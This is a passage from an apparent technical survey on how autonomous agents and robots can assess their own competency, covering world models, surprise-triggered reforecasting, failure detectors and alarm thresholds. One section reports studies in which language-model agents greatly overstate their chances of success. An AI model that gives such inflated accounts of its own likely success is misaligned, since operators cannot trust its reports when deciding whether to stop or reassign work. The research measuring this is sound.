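Engineers can write a world model by hand if they know the physics and the road network. Otherwise they can train one on recorded runs, as Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, did for two simulated control tasks. Their model receives one real observation, the starting state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and has to forecast every later state from that and the agent's actions *a*:

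$$p(s_1,\ldots,s_T \mid s_0, a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0,\ldots,s_t, a_0,\ldots,a_t)$$

The model uses each forecast state to predict the next, so small errors can build up over a long forecast. The model also has to represent distinct possible outcomes separately. If a ball may roll to the left or right of a post, averaging the two outcomes puts the ball in an impossible position inside the post.

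The researchers used a variational autoencoder, a network that generates varied outputs from random numbers. During training, an encoder turns the run so far into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, *h*. A decoder receives a draw from this distribution, together with the current state and action, and predicts the next state. The network is recurrent, which means that both parts carry a memory from step to step. Training minimises the sum over all steps of

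$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}, h_t)\right] + \beta\, D\!\left(q(h_t) \,\|\, p(h_t)\right)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution *q* and a fixed, simple distribution *p*. After training, the researchers discard the encoder and draw the hidden numbers from *p*. The decoder can use these draws only if they resemble the ones it received in training, and the second term keeps them similar. The weight β rises from 0 to above 1 during training, because otherwise one term can dominate and the forecasts can lose their variety.

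Acharya and colleagues trained the world model on runs with random actions so that it would cover many situations and work with any policy. To forecast a task, a planner generates several sequences of actions, estimates which would earn the most reward, and returns the first action of that sequence. The world model then samples the next state, and the planner starts again from there. Many of these simulated runs give a distribution of outcomes.

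They compared the model with two others. A deterministic recurrent network had memory but always produced the same forecast from the same start, so it could only predict success with a probability of 0 or 1. A probabilistic network without memory output a bell curve for the next state at each step and drew from it.

In the CartPole task, a cart has to move back and forth to keep a pole upright. In the Pusher task, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target and leave it there at low speed. The researchers also made noisy versions of both tasks by adding random disturbances to the actions. In another version of Pusher, they set the arm to between 50% and 100% of its full strength without giving the models this value.

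The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always gave 50% would score 0.25.

| Task | Generative model with memory | Probabilistic model without memory | Deterministic model with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
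| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The generative model did best in every row, though its lead on CartPole without noise was small. The deterministic model forecasts only 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals its share of wrong forecasts, which was 48.5% on noisy CartPole. The model without memory did worse there than a constant forecast of 50%.

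Memory probably helped with the hidden arm strength because it lets a simulated arm stay weak for a whole run. A model without memory can make the arm weak at one step and strong at the next, and over a long run the weak and strong steps tend to cancel out.

The scores are harder to compare between rows because they also depend on how often the agent succeeds. A forecaster that always gave the overall success rate *p* would have a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). If the arm succeeded on 95% of runs, that score would be 0.048, better than every score in the table. The calibration curve for Pusher is therefore useful evidence. It shows that the generative model's predicted probabilities were the closest of the three to the observed success rates, though they didn't match exactly.

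One set of simulated runs can be used to estimate the chances of several outcomes. From one starting position, 100 forecast runs gave an estimated 83% chance that the ball would reach its target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would exceed 0.8 metres per second. The dispatcher could likewise use the same runs to estimate the chances of a late arrival, a collision and an empty battery.

However, the states in these tasks have only 4 or 12 numbers, far fewer than a camera image. Acharya and colleagues also note that their model covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the kind due to chance. The spread of its forecasts reflects variation among the training runs and does not widen when the model has little relevant training data. The model can therefore make a confident but wrong forecast for a floor more slippery than any in that data.

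### Simulating again only after a surprise

The monitor could keep the forecast up to date by simulating the rest of the task again at every step, but that can be too slow. If one simulated run takes 0.2 seconds, a forecast from 100 runs takes 20 seconds on a single processor. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 200 metres in that time.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, instead make a new forecast only when an observation disagrees with the old one. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, works as follows:

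1. Before departure, simulate the task many times. Store the predicted distribution of each chosen signal at every time step, and report the confidence.
2. At each step of the real task, compare every signal with its stored prediction and compute its Surprise Index.
3. If the lowest index is above the threshold, keep the current forecast.
4. If it is at or below the threshold, simulate the rest of the task from the current state, replace the stored predictions and report the new confidence.

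The Surprise Index of an observation is the total predicted probability of all values less likely than the one observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e':\,p(e')<p(e)} p(e')$$

For a continuous signal, an integral replaces the sum. An index near 0 means that almost no other observation would have been more surprising. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05.

Suppose the world model predicts how many craters the agent will see at the next step:

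| Craters seen | Predicted probability | Surprise Index | New simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.40 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 | No |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | Yes |

The rule also triggers a new forecast when conditions are better than predicted. If the world model had predicted four to six craters and the agent saw none, the index would be close to 0 and the new forecast would probably be more favourable.

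A threshold of 0.05 can trigger unnecessary simulations at more than 5% of steps, because the index leaves out the probability of the observed value itself. In the crater example, the agent sees two or three craters with a probability of 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15, so even a perfectly accurate world model would trigger a new simulation at 15% of such steps. For a continuous signal, the omission makes no difference and the rate is 5%.

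Using several signals raises the rate again. Take two continuous signals that are independent of each other and from one step to the next, with an accurate world model for both. The chance of at least one trigger in 20 steps is

$$1 - 0.95^{2 \times 20} \approx 87\%$$

An unnecessary trigger uses extra computing time, but it is less serious than a false alarm because the new forecast should be about the same as the old one and the vehicle can carry on. With these two signals, the monitor would rerun the simulation about twice in 20 steps on average, compared with 20 times if it did so at every step. To keep the chance of any unnecessary trigger in 20 steps to 5%, the engineers would need a threshold of about 0.0013, but the monitor would then miss more real changes.

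The rule can also miss a steady departure from the forecast. Suppose the crater prediction is the same at each of ten steps, and the agent sees one crater every time. None of the observations triggers a new simulation, yet if the steps were independent, the chance of seeing at least one crater at all ten would be about one in 10,000 under the world model. A running total of the deviations would catch this. The rule also checks each signal separately, so it misses cases where two values are each ordinary but should never occur together.

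Alarms that don't need a world model can also detect unusual observations, but outcome assessment estimates whether those observations affect the task. For example, a new row of craters behind the vehicle may be very surprising but leave the forecast unchanged.

### Two experiments with craters and dust

Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that carried cargo across a 50-by-50 grid to one of three goals. Hitting too many craters broke the agent. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements less predictable. The agent could see obstacles up to 10 squares away. The researchers trained a separate policy for each goal and used no obstacles in training, so that the agent would not learn to cope with them. It could therefore protect itself only by choosing a better goal.

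The monitor tracked the number of craters and the number of dust zones in view. Because the sensor could see ahead, a surprise could trigger a new forecast before the agent drove into the obstacles. The agent then headed for whichever goal had the highest confidence.

In the first experiment, the agent made 100 delivery attempts with each of three methods of choosing a goal: at random, from a single forecast at the start, and from a forecast revised after surprises. When the obstacles stayed in place, both forecasting methods led to significantly more deliveries than random choice and did not differ significantly from each other. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the agent's knowledge, revising the forecast led to significantly more deliveries than either other method. This is strong evidence that, in this simulator, relying on an outdated forecast reduces deliveries and that revising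 it recovers some of the loss.

The comparison doesn't include an agent that reruns its simulation at every step or at regular intervals, so we can't tell how much computing time the trigger saved or how many deliveries were lost because it reacted too late.

The second experiment tested whether confidence moved in the right direction, but didn't test calibration. The agent pursued a single goal under two sequences of changes, with 100 runs of each. In one, the grid began empty, obstacles appeared at step 10, and they disappeared at step 30. In the other, the grid began with obstacles, they disappeared at step 10, and new ones appeared at step 30. At the start and after both changes, average confidence was significantly higher in whichever sequence had no obstacles at the time.

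Both experiments gave the world model a major advantage because it was a copy of the simulator, with the same rules of movement, and could be wrong only about the positions of obstacles. Once the agent saw the new obstacles, the world model could forecast their effect correctly. A real vehicle's world model will also be wrong about tyres, brakes and slopes.

Simulating again may not help with such errors. If the road is wet and the world model assumes that it is dry, the vehicle will slide further than predicted and trigger a new simulation. The new forecast will start from the correct position but still assume a dry road, so it will underestimate the next slide too. The monitor also needs to update its estimate of the road surface, for example with a vector inferred from the vehicle's recent movements. Until it can do that, the vehicle should be cautious after repeated forecast errors, even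 if the latest confidence value is high.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) moves on to teams of people and robots, where a robot's competency can guide how much autonomy it gets.

### Checking what a robot can do from a written description

World models forecast how a task will go, but a robot may lack something the task requires, such as a working gripper. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check for this. Their software writes a text file that describes the robot's joints, sensors, control interfaces and limits. Before the robot acts, the language model compares the request with this file, a map of the objects the robot has seen, and the control interfaces that are currently running. If something is missing, the language model records the task as blocked.

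The file marks missing information as "unknown" and distinguishes a completed command from its physical result. For example, the gripper's controller can confirm that the fingers reached their target position, but not that they are still holding a can. This robot has no sensor for that, so the file marks whether it is holding an object as "unknown". A forecast that treated the controller's message as proof of a successful grasp would be too optimistic.

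Guarino and colleagues tested the file with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and a simulated one-armed TIAGo robot. The model had to write a program that would pick up a drinks can and put it on a sofa. With the file, it produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the file, all 19 of its attempts failed, and it reached the 110-minute limit with no working program.

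The comparison used one run in each condition, so part of the difference may be luck. It measured how quickly the model could write a program for a task that the robot could do in both conditions. A test of self-assessment would need to include impossible tasks as well as possible ones, and count how often the model wrongly accepted or rejected a task. The study reports no probabilities of success, and the file is more like a checklist than a forecast. With the file, the model could still fail on 6 of 10 grasps that the robot was equipped to make.

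### Language-model agents that forecast their own success

A language-model agent can also skip the simulation and state its chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after it ended. The copy could read files but not run code.

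After the work ended, the average forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex was a 73% chance of success, and its actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecasts made during the work are more relevant to revision. The ranking score in the table is how often successes had higher forecasts than failures, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

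| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of the work | Ranking score at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude's average forecast came much closer to its success rate by the halfway point, but its ranking score fell almost to chance. This happened because its forecasts dropped on nearly all tasks, and slightly more on the ones it went on to complete. An operator who stopped the runs with falling forecasts would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

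Asking the copy to look for bugs in the finished work reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for successes and failures by about the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. A statistical correction to the original forecasts gave better calibration. But if a model can barely rank its own attempts, its corrected forecasts will mostly stay close to its average success rate. Such forecasts are calibrated but of little use for deciding when to stop.

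The drift can also go the other way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models revise their forecasts after every action on a set of programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its forecasts, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy, and the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Correcting every agent's forecasts with one fixed adjustment for progress would therefore be unwise.

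Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies, but overconfidence persists in recent tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models' forecasts of their success on two sets of command-line tasks, made from the task description alone. All the models were overconfident. The gap between forecast and actual success was 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

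Training can improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence *c* at every step of household tasks in a text-based game. After each attempt, every step received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* was 1 if the attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

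$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. An agent that always claims 100% loses reward whenever it fails.

Before training, confidence averaged 48% across all steps, although only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Four versions of the training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%, and cut the average gap between stated confidence and observed success from 0.42 to at most 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, but the ranking of steps by confidence also improved. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

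Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Here, training produced no detectable improvement over the untrained model on the household tasks. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a second text-based game, it did get better at recognising failing attempts during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

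A dispatcher could use such an agent's forecast to decide which jobs to give it. To revise the forecast during a job, the monitor would still need evidence about that attempt, such as a crater the world model didn't predict.

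## Recognising conditions the agent has not met

Training fits a performance predictor only to the conditions in its test results. In any other conditions the predictor still outputs a number, and training does nothing to move that number towards 50%. It can therefore make the same kind of mistake as a world model that assumes dry roads and forecasts a safe trip in a storm.

Suppose the engineers fit a simple predictor to one measurement, the brightness *b* of the image, which runs from 0 at dusk to 1 at noon. In their tests the agent succeeded 80% of the time at dusk and 99% of the time at noon, which gives the curve

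$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.39 + 3.21\,b)}}$$

One evening the low sun shines straight into the lens and the brightness reaches 1.5. The predictor outputs 99.8%, its highest estimate so far, although the glare has hidden the road. More inputs don't remove the problem. MindfuL's performance predictor used a full set of topic proportions, but its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 68% on a new arrangement of obstacles. The monitor therefore needs a separate measure of how closely its evidence resembles the current case.

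### Counting similar experiences

MindfuL counts the past experiences that are similar to the current one. It stores the topic proportions of the agent's training images and compares the current proportions *P* with each stored set *Q* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Take a current image with three topics in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its divergence from a stored image with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is

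$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 \approx 0.03$$

and its divergence from a stored image with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} = 1.362 + 0 - 0.195 \approx 1.17$$

With a cut-off of 0.1, for example, the first stored image would count as similar and the second would not. MindfuL then looks up how often the agent succeeded in the similar cases and which strategies it used. A sample screen in Allen's dissertation shows a count of 8,312 and labels the situation "suitable" and "familiar".

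MindfuL's topic model describes each scene with only a few of the available topics, so many proportions are zero or close to it. A topic that is absent from the current image adds nothing to the sum. But if a topic is present in the current image and has a proportion of exactly zero in the stored image, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. For example, a current image with (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) is infinitely far from a stored image with (0.70, 0.30, 0), although the two are almost the same. If we swap the two images, the divergence is only 0.01.

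Engineers can replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. If a topic makes up 30% of the current image and is missing from the stored one, its term in the sum is 1.7 with a replacement value of 0.001 and 3.8 with a value of one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no replacement value. It compares each image with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results, so it is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For the nearly identical pair above, it is about 0.004.

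The image count can also overstate the evidence, because a camera recording 30 frames a second takes 8,312 images in under five minutes. The number of separate drives would be a better guide to the agent's experience.

Allen tested whether the count of similar experiences would reveal a broken sensor. When the robot's camera fell out of its housing in the simulator, the count dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. This is encouraging because the monitor can detect such a fault without a detector built for it. But this was a single simulated event, and a fallen camera changes the entire image. A few droplets on the lens would probably shift the topics much less.

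The remaining 200 experiences could also mislead the operator. If the agent had succeeded in all of them, the lower 95% confidence limit on its success rate would be 98.5%. But those images were taken before the camera fell, so they are poor evidence of how the agent performs afterwards. Here, the sudden drop in the number of matching experiences is more informative than the agent's success rate in those that still match.

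### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A low count means the monitor lacks evidence, which is different from evidence of failure. Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they rejected exactly those. They then checked how many of a network's errors this caught, in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset.

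In 18 of the combinations, the unfamiliar images showed things for which the network had no category. The detector should always reject such images, because any answer the network gives is wrong. Even here, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened copies. In those tests, it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

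One of their examples shows what happens as photographs of animals and vehicles get brighter:

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

This table shows no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. Suppose the engineers draw the line at a factor of 2, and the network receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at that brightness. It gets 63 of the original images and 196 of the altered ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images rejects all the altered ones, so it catches 76% of the errors, but 804 of its 1,000 warnings are false alarms about images the network got right. At a factor of 4, most of the warnings would be justified.

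Guérin and colleagues also found a small improvement that takes almost no extra effort. Engineers often fit a monitor to all of the network's training images, as examples of safe inputs, but one network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers left out the misclassified images, one simple monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and about 68% of its warnings were still justified.

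They mention a clearer definition of unfamiliarity, under which a set of images is outside the distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. An operator would find this much more useful. But applying it requires knowing the network's accuracy in the new conditions, and on the road there are no correct labels to measure that accuracy against.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

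*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that new images alone are not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy under new conditions. Let *x* be an image and *y* the right answer. Even if the engineers know everything about the old conditions, *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*, *y*), and how often each image occurs in the new ones, *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*), they still don't know *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the image. No method can find the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some assumption leaves only one possibility for *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*). The engineers could use a method that worked for every classifier to pick the best one, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new conditions.

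The small vehicle can illustrate this. Suppose that each image either contains a dark shape or doesn't, and that the detector answers "blocked" whenever there is one. In 1,000 test images from the old road, 180 contain a dark shape, and half of those shapes are obstacles and half are shadows. On a new road, 500 of 1,000 images contain a dark shape. The new road may have more obstacles, or it may have more of every kind of dark shape, shadows included:

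| | Old road | New road, more obstacles | New road, more dark shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a dark shape | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, really blocked | 90 | 450 | 250 |
| Images without a dark shape | 820 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, really free | 810 | 450 | 494 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 74% |

The two explanations produce the same images, so the monitor cannot determine from them whether the accuracy is 90% or 74%. The column with more obstacles is an example of label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes but each kind of scene looks the same as before. The last column is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the chance of each answer for a given image does not. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is correct for one kind of shift must be wrong for the other. Unless the engineers can rule out some kinds of change, the new images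 are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Practical methods therefore depend on assumptions that their users may not notice. A performance predictor relies on something close to covariate shift, meaning that for a given description of the conditions, the agent succeeds as often on the road as it did in the tests. The test data must also include the new conditions. The similarity count shows whether the tests included comparable cases, but not whether the success rate in them has stayed the same.

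Other methods average the network's confidence scores, which works only if the scores are calibrated in the new conditions, and those of networks calibrated on familiar data usually aren't. Another approach takes several sets of images with known answers, measures how far each set is from the training data, and fits a line that relates this distance to accuracy. Users have to assume that the same line will hold for the next change in conditions.

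Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose the detector gets 95% of 1,000 familiar test images right. The engineers choose a confidence threshold so that 50 of those images, matching the number of errors, fall below it. If 200 of the next 1,000 images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Majumdar and colleagues' predictions for the robot arm use the same idea.

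Across a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it assumes that the share of images with confidence below a threshold set in familiar conditions will still match the error rate in new ones. If dust on the lens makes the detector answer "free" with high confidence every time, no image falls below the threshold and the estimated accuracy is 100%. The method also estimates only the average accuracy over many images, so it can't show which obstacle the detector missed.

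A few correct labels can be more useful than any of these methods. In the table, 90% of the dark shapes are obstacles under one explanation and 50% under the other. If a person or a LiDAR sensor checked 20 of them, the expected number of obstacles would be 18 under the first explanation and 10 under the second, so the count would usually be enough to tell which is correct.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

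A robot arm may take several seconds or minutes over a task, so a monitor can also look for signs that the current attempt is going wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector for policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The detector learns only from successful demonstrations, because a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. For example, one policy that tried to put a square nut on a peg sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it or left it tilted on the peg.

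At each step, FAIL-Detect reduces the robot's observations, its planned actions or both to a single score, and a high score suggests failure. The researchers compared nine scores. The most reliable was a new one, logpZO, which uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. If *O* is the current observation and *f*(*O*) is the change the network makes to it, the score is

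$$\left\| O + f(O) \right\|^2$$

An observation unlike those in the demonstrations tends to end up far from zero and so gets a high score.

Random network distillation came second. The engineers give one network fixed random weights and train another to copy its outputs on successful runs. The copy is trained only on those runs, so its outputs differ more from the original's when the observations or actions are unusual.

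An older method, STAC, compares the policy's successive plans. Each plan covers several future steps, so consecutive plans overlap, and a large disagreement in the overlap suggests a problem. To measure the disagreement, STAC generates 256 possible plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds in the researchers' tests, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the logpZO score.

### Setting the alarm threshold

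These scores have no natural unit, so engineers need a threshold for deciding when a score is too high. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a set of successful runs and doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses an especially simple version, setting the threshold for each task at the highest score recorded in any of 19 successful runs. If these runs and a new successful run are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

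For *n* successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest of the runs' highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and a limit of 1% needs 99. Since the method uses the highest score from each run, the limit covers the run as a whole. The Surprise Index threshold, by contrast, applied to each step separately, so unnecessary triggers added up over a long task.

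FAIL-Detect's threshold also changes during the run. Some stages of a task, such as gripping an object, may produce high scores even when all is well. The threshold at step *t* is

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,s_t$$

where μ<sub>t</sub> is the average score of successful runs at that step and *s*<sub>t</sub> is a measure of how much the scores normally vary there. A separate group of successful runs sets *h*, by the same kind of ranking as before. Suppose the average score is 2 while the arm approaches an object and 6 while it grips. A fixed threshold of 8 would miss a jump to 7 during the approach. With *s*<sub>t</sub> equal to 1 throughout and *h* equal to 1.5, the threshold is 3.5 during the approach and 7.5 during the grip, so the jump sets off the alarm.

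Xu and colleagues tested STAC with its original fixed threshold and with one that changed over time. On the nut task, where successful runs took an average of 151 steps, the average detection time was 352 steps with the fixed threshold and 119 with the changing one. The changing threshold sped up detection in all eight simulated settings but reduced accuracy in three.

The 5% false-alarm limit is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher, even if conditions stay the same. With 19 runs, about one set in 20 leads to a true rate above 14.6%. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, only 12 runs set the width of the band. Even if the highest value from 12 runs is used, the lowest false-alarm limit they can guarantee is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

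The limit also does not restrict how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random scores would stay within the 5% limit and catch about 5% of failures.

### Detection rates and delays

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including the nut task and one where two arms pass a hammer between them. In some runs, a camera jumped 10 centimetres upwards partway through. They also used a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To change the conditions, they pulled the towel during the task, started with it crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or gave the robot a green cleaning towel after it had trained with white and grey ones.

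Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, using the best score in each test. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the percentage of failures that the detector flags and the percentage of successes that it leaves alone. A detector that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures. The averages are somewhat optimistic because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will work best.

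With the best scores, the alarm came on average before a successful run would have finished. On the nut task, the score often jumped just as the nut slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it is too late to prevent the drop.

FAIL-Detect needs a new detector for each task, whereas *SAFE* (2025) trains one detector for many tasks. The detector is for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. At each step, a small network takes less than a millisecond to compute a failure score from the activations of the policy's last layer. Training requires both failed and successful runs, but each run needs only one label, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

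In simulation, the researchers tested the method on three policies and a reproduction of one of them. They kept some tasks out of the detector's training. The table shows how often a failed run got a higher score than a successful one, averaged over the simulated tests, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The logpZO and random-network methods in this comparison also learned from failed runs.

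| Method | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The activations of failing runs from different tasks sometimes fell in the same region, which helps explain why the detector could work on new tasks. On a real robot arm, the pattern was much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. On new tasks, no method scored above 0.64. The researchers suggest that these tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

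The LIBERO simulator, which supplied most of the simulated tasks, ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue until time is up, so a detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same length. They report that, in simulation, SAFE's alarms could come before the point at which a person judged that the robot had failed.

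Other detectors are designed to distinguish harmless surprises from likely failures. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines evidence of a series of unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty about the policy's next action. A new tablecloth may be unfamiliar, but the task may well succeed if the policy still clearly favours one action. FIPER needs no failed runs, and its developers report that it predicts failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. They tested it only on policies trained for a single task.

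*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) detects failures in two stages. The first compares each observation with stored demonstrations and flags anomalies using a conformal threshold. In the second, a vision-language model discards anomalies that don't threaten the task, such as a harmless change in the scene. The second stage can only remove alarms, so it cannot raise the false-alarm rate, but it can discard a real failure, and the conformal threshold does not protect against that.

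The surgical-robot study tested its detectors on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Three people marked when each failure began, except for failures that the researchers induced in simulation, and an alarm before that point did not count as a detection. This rule stops a detector from getting credit for an alarm that preceded a failure by chance, but it also gives no credit for correctly predicting a failure.

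A test set with four failures for every success can make a detector seem more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes. In a test set of 320 failures and 80 successes, it would raise 256 justified alarms and 4 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be justified. If only one run in 100 fails, 10,000 runs would produce 80 justified alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be justified.

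### When the threshold no longer fits

The conformal limit depends on the next successful run being exchangeable with the calibration runs, and new conditions can break that assumption. Suppose that at noon the highest score in each successful run follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then 13.3. In rain, the agent still succeeds, but reflections raise the mean to 13, so 44% of successful runs trigger a false alarm. Fog might instead lower the scores of failed runs, so that the detector misses more of them.

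In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set with the camera in its normal position still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, false alarms became much more common under new starting conditions, such as the crumpled towel. Most detectors did worse with their old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That is reasonable if the operator cares about smooth movement, but the definition of success should then include it before testing begins.

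*SAFE* had a similar problem with new tasks. The researchers set its thresholds using familiar tasks, then tested those thresholds on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its intended limit on two of the five sets of tests and exceeded it on the other three. None of the methods they compared kept to the limit on all five.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each set of conditions, based on successful runs in those conditions. Xu and colleagues tried this on the real robot, and it reduced the excess false alarms. They also suggest adjusting the permitted false-alarm rate while the robot works.

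For the small vehicle, 19 successful approaches in rain would be enough to set a rain threshold with a 5% limit on false alarms. That is far fewer than the 299 flawless trials needed to claim a 99% success rate, but the threshold does not show how often the vehicle will fail in rain. On the first rainy day the engineers have no such approaches, so if the similarity count is low, the monitor should warn the operator that the 5% limit may no longer hold.

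## Deciding what to do with a low estimate

On the first rainy day, the vehicle will still hit the embankment unless a low estimate makes it slow down, stop or take another road. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance how low an estimate must be to trigger a fallback, and which fallback to use.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails, *F* the cost of a failure and *S* the cost of the fallback. Continuing has an expected cost of *pF*. If the fallback always prevents the failure, its cost is *S*, so the vehicle should continue while

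$$pF < S \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{S}{F}$$

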